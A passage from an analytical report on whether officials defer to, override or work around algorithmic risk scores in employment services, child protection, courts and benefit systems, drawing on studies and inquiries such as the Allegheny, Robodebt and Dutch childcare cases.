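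Most decisions did not change either. Caseworkers assigned programmes, imposed sanctions and set the required number of job applications at about the same rates with and without predictions. The exception was early meetings for jobseekers with short predictions (90 days or less). The share of this group who had a second meeting within a month rose by about 6 percentage points. The share who found work within three months rose by about 7 points, but this difference was no longer clear after a year.

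Caseworkers had good reason to give the barometer little weight. When the algorithm predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the actual difference averaged only 4 days. When caseworkers predicted the same difference, it averaged 33 days. So their reluctance was not algorithm aversion. They also had no recommendation to override, because the barometer only predicted an outcome.

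An earlier pilot did recommend decisions. In *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) describe a trial in 21 Swiss employment offices in 2005. Their system predicted how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have in the coming year after each type of programme or after none. It therefore estimated who would benefit, while ordinary profiling estimates only who is at risk. The researchers gave 146 randomly chosen caseworkers access to the predictions and withheld it from 137 others. They randomised caseworkers rather than jobseekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might have applied them to the rest.

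Caseworkers with access had a one-hour introduction and were free to ignore the system. They looked at the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and hardly ever in Geneva.

Behncke and colleagues then checked how often the caseworker's choice in the next 90 days matched the system's top recommendation. The two matched for 12% of jobseekers, or 29% counting every option that the system could not reliably distinguish from the best. The researchers had also calculated recommendations for a comparison group of caseworkers who never saw them, and their choices matched just as often. The matches were evidently coincidence, and without the comparison group one could easily have mistaken the 29% for partial compliance.

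The system did not change which programmes were chosen, so it could hardly affect employment, and Rambjer notes that the trial found no significant difference in employment between the groups. The trial is poor evidence on whether the predictions were any good, because they might have helped if caseworkers had used them.

One reason caseworkers didn't follow the system may be that they had different goals. The system maximised stable employment over the next year. In a survey, only 25% of Swiss caseworkers named a rapid return to work as their main goal for low-skilled clients, while 40% named improving the person's situation. Behncke and colleagues also suspect overconfidence. They concluded that a trial of such a system would need to give caseworkers incentives to follow it, but warned that removing discretion would waste caseworkers' knowledge of their clients and make caseworkers less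 motivated. Canada abandoned a similar system before trialling it, partly because staff feared for their jobs.

### Why Polish caseworkers rarely overrode the algorithm

Polish job centres used profiling from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch. Caseworkers disliked the algorithm, but recorded overrides were very rare.

The algorithm scored a computer-based interview and put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the help available. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, gives the shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. The third profile reduced a person's chances of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in it.

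The quality of the algorithm's advice does not explain the lack of overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm relied on unreliable data and a misapplied psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

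Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Psychologists might suspect automation bias, but Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which officials work. The 2025 study, of the Polish system, groups the causes under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

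On the policy side, the 2022 article points to ambiguous policy and electronic surveillance. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that caseworkers were allowed to change a profile, but the software recorded the change and they were supposed to type in a justification. They did not have to justify accepting the profile. A caseworker who is unsure what the ministry wants, and knows that it can see every change, may reasonably leave a doubtful profile alone.

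The organisational causes include working conditions and how managers communicated the policy to staff. Typing one justification takes little time, but a caseworker with a long queue who types one for every doubtful profile will fall behind. A manager who treats overrides as mistakes can discourage staff from making them, even without forbidding them.

Professional causes concern how caseworkers understand their own role. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that individual caseworkers differed in how they saw responsibility for the decision. A caseworker who thinks the computer decides has little reason to correct it, even if the official rules allow human discretion.

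The technology also made correction harder. The system answered eight of the 24 interview questions from existing records. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that the authorities kept the scoring confidential, so unemployed people did not know how their answers affected their profile. They could complain about the result but could not easily show a caseworker which answer had caused it.

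Caseworkers also used some discretion that the override statistics did not record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe staff working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, the interview question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, and a caseworker could change the score by choosing a different one. The computer would then produce the profile the caseworker wanted, and the records would show that the caseworker agreed with it.

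Swedish caseworkers could openly do something similar by correcting a jobseeker's details and rerunning the algorithm. New information at the first meeting changed the recommendation in about 5% of cases. If the caseworker then accepts the new recommendation, the case does not count as an override, even though the caseworker has changed the result.

### How to interpret an override rate

A low override rate can mean that officials defer to the algorithm, agree with it, or find overriding it too burdensome. The remedy depends on the reason. Training officials to question the advice might reduce deference, but it would not help Polish caseworkers who already thought the algorithm was wrong.

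An agency can separate deference from agreement by withholding the advice in a random sample of cases, as the Swiss pilot did, and recording what officials decide. If they make the same decisions without the advice, they were not deferring. An agency that cannot withhold advice can look for a jump in decisions at the algorithm's cutoff, as Rambjer did, though this only covers borderline cases.

A different test is needed to find out whether the extra work of overriding discourages staff from doing it. An agency could drop the written justification in randomly chosen offices, or require one for agreement as well, and see whether overrides increase. Sweden's removal of the committee rule in 2023 doesn't isolate this effect, because the agency introduced a new algorithm at the same time and a rise in overrides could be due to either change.

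More overrides would not necessarily be better. The Swedish caseworkers overrode their algorithm in about one case in seven, and jobseekers' employment was, if anything, slightly lower as a result. Any test of whether to make overriding easier should therefore also track outcomes for the people whose cases officials decide differently.

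## Records from child protection, police and courts

Override records rarely show what officials were thinking when they rejected the advice, but recordings of their meetings can reveal more. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from a child welfare office in Douglas County, Colorado, and found that workers rarely changed a decision to fit a risk score. Studies of other American agencies found that scores had more influence. Some studies of courts found that judges overrode risk scores more often for Black defendants.

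In most of the child protection studies, agency staff have to decide within minutes whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect from a teacher, doctor or relative. An algorithm uses records of the family's past contact with public services to predict how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years, and staff see the result as a score from 1 to 20. The Colorado tools do not use the new allegation, so a child with no history can have a low score even when a doctor has just reported a broken arm.

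### What workers said about the scores

The Douglas County transcripts cover 41 meetings and 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see scores. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, going through the family's history and the new allegation. Those who could see the score looked at it only after reaching a provisional decision.

When the score agreed with their decision, workers moved on, and the researchers found no case in which they questioned it. Workers had little use for middling scores, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a high or low score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to history or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about the circumstances. One team decided against investigating a report with a score of 19 because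 the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

A score changed the decision only twice. Both times the team had decided not to investigate, then saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other) and took further action. The article does not give the number of reports with visible scores, but if about half of the reports had them, workers changed their decision in roughly 2% of those.

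Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong association in either direction. It is compatible with a child who scores 20 having anywhere from a sixth to three times the odds of being investigated as a child who scores 1.

Workers doubted only the scores that disagreed with their own judgment, which looks like confirmation bias, although some of their reasons were good, since the tool did not take into account what the new report alleged. Other reasons were wrong. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. They may also have deferred less to the tool because they had committed to a decision before seeing the score and because the tool was new to them.

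For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats about algorithmic tools and found a similar pattern. The bureaucrats most often combined the tool with their own judgment. Aversion was the next most common response, and deference was rare. Interviews are weak evidence on deference, though, because people may not notice that they defer or may not want to admit it.

Police officers and court staff have sometimes resisted more openly. Eiermann and colleagues cite research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin on crime prediction in American policing and courts, where some staff dragged their feet or tried to discourage colleagues from using the tools. Eiermann's team saw nothing like this in Douglas County, perhaps because child welfare workers tend to have short careers and a weak position in their institution. The Dutch police officers in the vignette study trusted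 contrary advice less, but a survey cannot show whether officers would obstruct a real system.

### Whether falling substantiation rates show deference

Wu (2025), in *Routinized Deference*, argues that child welfare workers under time pressure default to algorithmic recommendations and spend their time verifying them instead of analysing the case. Using national records for 2010–2023, Wu compared counties that adopted screening algorithms with counties that did not, mainly by their substantiation rate, the share of investigations that confirm the alleged maltreatment.

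The method is called difference-in-differences. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the average substantiation rates in adopting counties before and after adoption, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ the rates in comparison counties over the same period. The estimated effect is

$$\Delta = (A_1 - A_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

If the rate falls from 20% to 16% in adopting counties and from 20% to 19% elsewhere, $\Delta$ is −3 percentage points, or 15% of the original rate. Counties adopted algorithms in different years, so Wu used a "stacked" version, which makes a separate comparison for each wave of adopters and pools the results. This keeps counties that already have an algorithm out of the comparison group for later adopters.

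Substantiation rates fell by about 15% after adoption. The number of investigations did not rise, and each took about a week longer. The fall occurred only in reports from professionals, which normally have a high substantiation rate.

None of these outcomes measures whether workers followed the scores. Deference could explain the fall in the rate, because workers who followed the scores would investigate families with long histories even when the new allegation was weak. But the rate would also fall if the agency began to demand stronger proof at about the time it bought the algorithm, and subtracting the trend in other counties does not remove the effect of such a change. Longer investigations could result from staff shortages or greater care.

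Substantiation rates can change greatly for reasons other than the choice of cases to investigate, as they did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires it to investigate every report in one category, mostly allegations of abuse, so the tool's score cannot affect which of these it investigates. Figures in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) show that the share of these reports that investigators substantiated still fell from a little over 20% to about 12% after the tool was introduced. For the other reports, mostly of neglect, staff used the score to decide whether to investigate, and the share that led to an investigation with nothing substantiated fell by 18%. The tool may therefore have improved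 the choice of cases while the substantiation rate for mandatory investigations fell sharply.

Wu's results are a reason to worry about what algorithms do to investigations, but they are weak evidence of deference.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

Allegheny County also provided an accidental test of whether staff follow bad advice. For some time after the launch, a fault fed wrong information into the tool, mostly by returning zeros for events that had happened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

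Staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but around 30% of the rest. Later decisions also supported their choices, as investigators accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the predicted risk of removal was in the top three of the 20 bands, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff could refuse it only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. The 57% is not an error rate, because the county investigated about 45% of reports overall and many of the mislabelled families still had fairly high correct scores. But outside the top three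 bands, staff investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose displayed score was correct.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can correct a faulty algorithm, but the staff may not have noticed any faults. They had the details of the call and could look up the correct records, and decisions based on that information would have matched the correct score more closely than the displayed one.

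They did pay some attention to the tool. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. Oddly, this share was about the same whether the displayed score was high or low. The tool may have prompted staff to read family histories more carefully regardless of the score, or there may have been too few cases with badly underestimated scores to reveal a difference.

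Overriding a correct score could also be justified. The first version of the tool displayed the higher of two predictions, one that the child would be removed from home and one that the child would be reported again. The county later dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's Department of Human Services.

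The Allegheny staff had learned the job without a score, and new recruits may depend on it more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. The less experienced workers may have been deferring to the scores. But the senior workers also investigated far more often in general, which by itself would lead them to disagree with more of the low scores.

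### Better decisions without agreement

The best evidence that a score can help officials comes from a trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers could see scores for a random half of families, and they recorded looking at them in at least 73% of those cases. They did not investigate high-scoring children any more often when they could see the scores.

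The score did not change the overall investigation rate, which was about 30%, or make high-scoring children more likely to be investigated. Yet children whose families were in the group with scores later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Injury admissions fell from an average of 0.17 per child to 0.13, or 21%.

With the score, workers seem to have chosen different families to investigate within each level of risk than they did without it. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the investigated children when workers had the score and 6% when they did not. In notes from the meetings, workers with a score more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports, which may explain the different choices. The tool summarised the family's history for them, so they may have had more attention left for the new allegation.

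The health result is fragile. Grimon and Mills had planned to examine six kinds of hospital visit, but had not planned to combine them into an index. The index improved by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of .046, but none of its six components was significant at the 5% level. Much of the benefit may come from a very small number of children. About 1.5% of children without scores were among the worst-off 1% of the whole sample, compared with 0.6% of those with scores, a difference of roughly 20 children.

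Still, an auditor who looked only at investigation rates by score would have concluded that the workers ignored the tool.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more often went into foster care, while little changed for the rest. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, so supervisors seem to have used the score sensibly rather than blindly. But fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries, because reports also depend on who is watching the family.

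The influence of a score can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limitation in a large county in the western United States, where teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other cases to a gentler form of assessment. It had no effect on either at higher risk, and the effects weakened over time. If officials had gradually come to rely on the tool, one would expect the effects to grow.

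### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

In studies of the Allegheny tool, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*) credit the staff with reducing racial disparity, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the figures are largely compatible because the two teams made different comparisons.

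| Who decides | Source | Gap between investigation rates for Black and white children |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff before the tool** | Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 points |
| **Staff with the tool** | Rittenhouse and colleagues | About 7.6 points |
| **Staff with the tool** | Cheng and colleagues | 9 points |
| **The tool alone (hypothetical)** | Cheng and colleagues | 20 points |

Cheng and colleagues compared real decisions with those the tool would have made alone. After the county sent corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and reached the same main conclusion. In interviews, workers described looking at the whole case and setting aside details they thought irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022)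 gives the example of a worker who disregarded a prison sentence from ten years earlier. Ignoring old convictions could narrow a racial gap even if the worker never thought about race.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool and found that the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Their before-and-after comparison is the right one for a county that wants to know whether adopting the tool made things worse. But measuring what the human reviewers contribute requires knowing what would have happened without them, even if the answer depends on a hypothetical cutoff.

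The gap narrowed most among the highest-scoring families, where it fell by 6 points, or about 65%. For most of these families, an investigation was the default and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it. A default can shrink a gap without changing anyone's attitude. Suppose staff would investigate 70% of high-risk Black families and 60% of high-risk white ones, and the default makes them investigate half of the families they otherwise would not. The rates become 85% and 80%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5.

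This result calls for caution because it comes from a comparison over time, and other changes in the county could have contributed. Yearly estimates show the overall gap falling sharply when the tool arrived and then partly recovering, although the improvement lasted among high-risk families. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who had data for a shorter period, did not find that the tool significantly changed racial disparities. Vaithianathan also has a stake in the tool, having helped prepare the methodology report in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

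Black and white children's risks may differ, so a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, and found that the gap fell from about 9–10 points to 6–7. But they inferred that potential from foster care placements. If the authorities remove Black children too readily, this measure will make some excessive investigations look justified.

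The Colorado trial also suggests that a score can reduce a racial gap, but the evidence is much weaker. Without scores, workers were 60 points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With scores, the difference almost disappeared. Only 170 Black children took part, and some groups in this comparison had little more than 20 of them. The 60-point gap is so much larger than the one in Allegheny that chance probably inflated it.

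Neither study can measure affinity bias. The Allegheny data identify each call screener by number but do not give their race, and Grimon and Mills had no demographic information on the workers.

### How judges depart from risk scores

American judges have also kept much of their discretion since risk scores were introduced. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when making bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that even that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

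De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright that found two sources of a growing racial gap in Kentucky. Judges in whiter counties followed recommendations based on the risk scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

The first source can create a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in one county follow 80% of recommendations to release a defendant, and judges in another follow 60%. If 70% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants recommended for release are in the first county, judges release 74% of the white defendants and 66% of the Black defendants in this group. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different regional trends, which suggests that much of the statewide change came from this first source. The second source,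 a difference in overrides by race, is closer to selective adherence, but judges may also have reacted to case details that the score left out.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of risk scores in Virginia sentencing, mentioned earlier, found that judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety.

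Maryland's sentencing recommendations sometimes contained human errors, which gave researchers another accidental test. For violent offences, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient but discounted those that were too harsh. In Allegheny County, staff were better at catching scores that were too low than too high. Officials may check advice more carefully when following it risks the mistake they most fear, such as leaving a child in danger or imprisoning someone for too long. In a benefit office under pressure to stop fraud, caseworkers might then notice fraud that the advice missed more readily than false accusations.

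So far, few trials have randomised access to pretrial scores. One, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, covered a single judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so it could hardly show how much judges differ. Eiermann and colleagues list it among the studies in which a tool's effects were uneven, modest or not statistically significant.

Decision-makers appear to differ a lot in how well they override algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Their study did not randomise access to scores. Rambjer used the same method in Sweden and similarly found that 80% of caseworkers chose worse than the algorithm. An agency that lets everyone override may lose accuracy in most offices to keep the knowledge of a few good decision-makers.

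### How closely these decisions resemble benefit decisions

The Colorado and Northampton trials are fairly relevant to benefit fraud checks, because choosing which claims to check is a lot like choosing which families to investigate. In both, an agency has far more cases than investigators, and it uses the score to choose where to look rather than to decide the outcome. Deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit is different, because a claimant who meets the conditions should get the money however many others also qualify.

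Child protection workers also had safeguards that many caseworkers lack. In Colorado they discussed each family as a team, and in Douglas County they did so before seeing the score. They also knew that the score did not include the new allegation, which gave them a specific reason to look further. A caseworker who reviews a fraud flag alone, without knowing what caused it, has less basis for questioning it.

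Judges are a poorer comparison for caseworkers. They have high status, considerable independence and no manager who expects them to clear a daily quota of cases, so they can ignore a score with little personal risk. The unequal overrides in Kentucky show that officials with such freedom can apply the same score differently to different groups. Caseworkers have less freedom to do this, but they probably also have less freedom to reject a wrong score.

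Allegheny's mandatory label may be the closest parallel to an automated benefit system. It made investigation the default, so staff needed approval not to investigate a family. They still declined to investigate a third of the labelled families, but they had the caller's account and the county's records to support their decisions. If a benefit office suspends payments by default when a score is high, a caseworker needs similar evidence to restore them, and the claimant may have no income while the caseworker looks for it.

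## What inquiries into benefit systems found

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select parents and then suspended their childcare benefit. Officials may have deferred to the model, but the Dutch data protection authority found that they also discriminated in their own investigations, and much of the harm came from rules that left staff little to decide. The scandal that followed may have influenced how civil servants answered the teacher survey.

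### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, the tax authority has administered the benefit, which pays part of parents' childcare costs. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that in 2013 the authority adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to be inaccurate or fraudulent. The model was partly self-learning, so it could change its risk profiles in response to new data without anyone rewriting the rules.

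Nationality was one of the system's inputs. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, which summarises such decisions, the tax authority used data on dual nationality to assess applications, to fight organised fraud and to classify applications automatically by risk. None of these purposes required the data, and the tax authority should have deleted it by January 2014. In 2018 it still held the data on 1.4 million Dutch citizens, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

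Officials did not need the model to discriminate. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported that the regulator also objected to tax inspectors using second nationality to decide which families to investigate. One complaint that led to the regulator's investigation came from a childminder agency in Eindhoven, which noticed in 2016 that a tax official had parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. Another came from a daycare centre in Almere where half the parents had lost their allowances, and almost all of those who lost them were of foreign origin, according to NL Times. The Almere complaint was a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of bias by itself, because the same pattern would appear without selection by origin if nearly all the centre's parents were of foreign origin.

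According to Amnesty International, the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications by hand did not know whether the model had selected them for an implausible number of childcare hours, the parent's nationality or something else. That could easily encourage deference, because an official who knows only that the model flagged an application as suspicious may keep looking until something turns up. But parents selected by the model also had their benefits suspended. If the suspension came before the review, the family went without the money even when the official later disagreed with the model.

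The repayment rules made things worse. Amnesty International describes harsh enforcement under which a small mistake could oblige parents to repay the whole allowance, and some families fell deeply into debt or lost their homes. Under such rules, a flagged parent who had left out a signature could owe thousands of euros even if an official saw that the parent was honest. The official would then be following the policy rather than deferring to the model.

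Managers sometimes told staff to discriminate. In a separate case about a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, an internal investigation found that tax office staff had been instructed to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Some of those officials may have been prejudiced and others just following orders, and the instructions don't show how many would have discriminated without them.

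The regulator investigated whether the tax authority had used personal data lawfully in the childcare cases, so it did not need to test for automation bias. Such a test would require files in which the evidence cleared the parent but the official followed the model anyway. It would also require similar files that the model had not flagged, to see whether officials treated them better. The regulator's findings don't help with affinity bias either, because they concern the nationality of the parents, not the inspectors.

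The regulator uncovered things that a survey of officials probably would not have. In 2017 the tax authority denied using second nationality to select people for checks. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that his staff had been "misled several times" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The government resigned over the scandal in early 2021.

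### Robodebt and the removal of review

In Australia, the Robodebt scheme largely removed officials' judgment from the calculation of welfare debts. It began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the library record of Catherine Holmes's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme relied on "income averaging". Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the system divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

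The estimate is right for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Let $y_i$ be a person's true income in fortnight $i$, $Y$ their income for the year and $b(y)$ the benefit due to someone with fortnightly income $y$. If the person reported everything correctly, the false debt over the fortnights $B$ in which they received benefit is

$$D = \sum_{i \in B}\left[b(y_i) - b\!\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right)\right]$$

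Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses their job. They correctly report no income for the remaining 13 fortnights and receive a benefit of A$500 each time. Averaging their income over the year makes them appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, they appear to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. They owe nothing, but the system would bill them for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

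Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, perhaps because it also counts debts that did not depend on averaging. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

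Robodebt shows how much damage a bad formula can do without review. It is not evidence of automation bias, because when the system raised a debt by itself, no official was involved who could have deferred to it. The case also does not show how many of the formula's mistakes reviewers would have caught.

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said the commission's central message was that there should have been a human in the loop. A human reviewer would have helped if they could ask for payslips and cancel the debt. An official ordered to treat average income as proof would have raised the same debts more slowly. The commission also recommended giving people a clear way to seek review and letting independent experts examine the rules. Outside experts can spot a mistake that affects everybody, which a caseworker who sees one file at a time may take for an unusual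 case.

The government had information about the problem. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

### Why scandals can't show how often reviewers fail

An inquiry is often the only way to learn that managers ignored legal advice or that an official had no power to stop a payment. But it can't show how often reviewers fail, because governments don't open inquiries into offices where reviewers caught the mistakes.

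Suppose, as an invented example, that staff defer blindly in 100 of 1,000 benefit offices, and that a scandal occurs in 10% of those offices and 1% of the others. There would be 10 scandals in those offices and 9 in the rest. Inquiries would find blind deference in more than half of the scandals, although it occurs in only a tenth of the offices.

More generally, if a share $s$ of offices have deferential staff, and scandals occur at rate $f_1$ in those offices and $f_0$ in the rest, the share of scandals that involve deference is

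$$\frac{s f_1}{s f_1 + (1-s) f_0}$$

The inquiries reveal only this fraction. Calculating $s$ from it requires knowing how much deference raises the risk of a scandal, which is usually part of what one wants to find out.

The same applies to bias. A scandal about discrimination can show that officials used nationality, but calculating the difference in percentage points requires comparable claims from other people, including those nobody investigated. Offices without a scandal aren't necessarily better, since people who wrongly lose a small benefit may never complain. Measuring these failures requires routine records from systems that are still running.

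### The British model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published some statistics of this kind. It uses a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment. The DWP has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). If the model rates a request as high risk, the DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker approves or refuses the request. The auditors report estimated savings of £4.4 million over three years, but the DWP could not say what the model had cost.

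*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment for 2024–25, describes safeguards for caseworkers' reviews of requests for advances. Caseworkers do not see the risk score, and the department does not tell them that the model referred the request. It also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low risk. These safeguards address automation bias more directly than a warning would, since caseworkers can hardly defer to a score they do not know exists.

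If 95 of every 100 referred requests are high risk, caseworkers will still soon learn that a referral tends to mean a suspicious request. How well the mixing works therefore depends on how many low-risk requests are included, which the DWP has not published. In its official transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP withholds the scale of use and most technical details. Hiding the score also has a drawback, because seeing it may help staff notice things, as it seems to have done in the Colorado child protection trial.

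The DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud. It says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that it sampled the same fraction of both groups or weighted the results. If half the sample came from each group, without weighting, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group, even if caseworkers approved every low-risk request, so the ratio could not exceed 2. If the DWP did use one of those methods, caseworkers refused high-risk requests at least 2.9 times as often as low-risk ones without knowing the scores, which is decent evidence that the model detects something caseworkers also consider suspicious.

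The fairness assessment compares how often the model referred different groups and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that a caseworker refused the advance.

| Group and comparison | Referral rate (ratio) | Share of referrals correct (ratio) | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24, against 35–44** | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| **Aged 55–65, against 35–44** | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
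| **Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals** | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| **Couples, against single claimants** | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| **Reported an illness, against no illness** | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. This is a poor test, because the DWP counted the result for couples as a sign that the model was working. If half of single claimants' referrals were correct, only 12% of couples' would be, yet the model referred couples almost as often as single claimants. The result for non-UK nationals looks better in this respect, because caseworkers refused about the same share of referred requests from them as from UK nationals.

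But an equal share of correct referrals still leaves more honest non-UK claimants to deal with a check. Let $R$ be the referral ratio, $k$ the ratio for correct referrals and $d$ the share of correct referrals in the comparison group. The relative chance that a request leads to a referral that the caseworker then rejects is

$$F = R \times \frac{1-kd}{1-d}$$

The DWP published only ratios, so $d$ is unknown. If it is between 20% and 50%, non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals to go through a check and then receive the money. For people aged 55–65, the figure is between 3.1 and 4.0. The harm was usually small because the typical delay was one day, although claimants also had to find extra evidence.

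These calculations count a referral as correct whenever the caseworker refused the advance, even if the refusal was wrong. If caseworkers are too quick to refuse foreigners, the model will look more accurate for foreigners than it is. The National Audit Office explains that the DWP also feeds caseworkers' decisions back into the model, which could lead it to refer more foreigners. Hiding the score does not prevent this, because the bias would begin with the caseworker. If caseworkers also refuse low-risk requests more often when the claimant is foreign, the model's referrals are not the only source of the gap, but the fairness assessment does not break down those refusals by nationality.

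The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that classified information convinced the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That finding doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, which could come from something associated with nationality, such as a short record of earlier claims.

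### Machine learning in Universal Credit reviews

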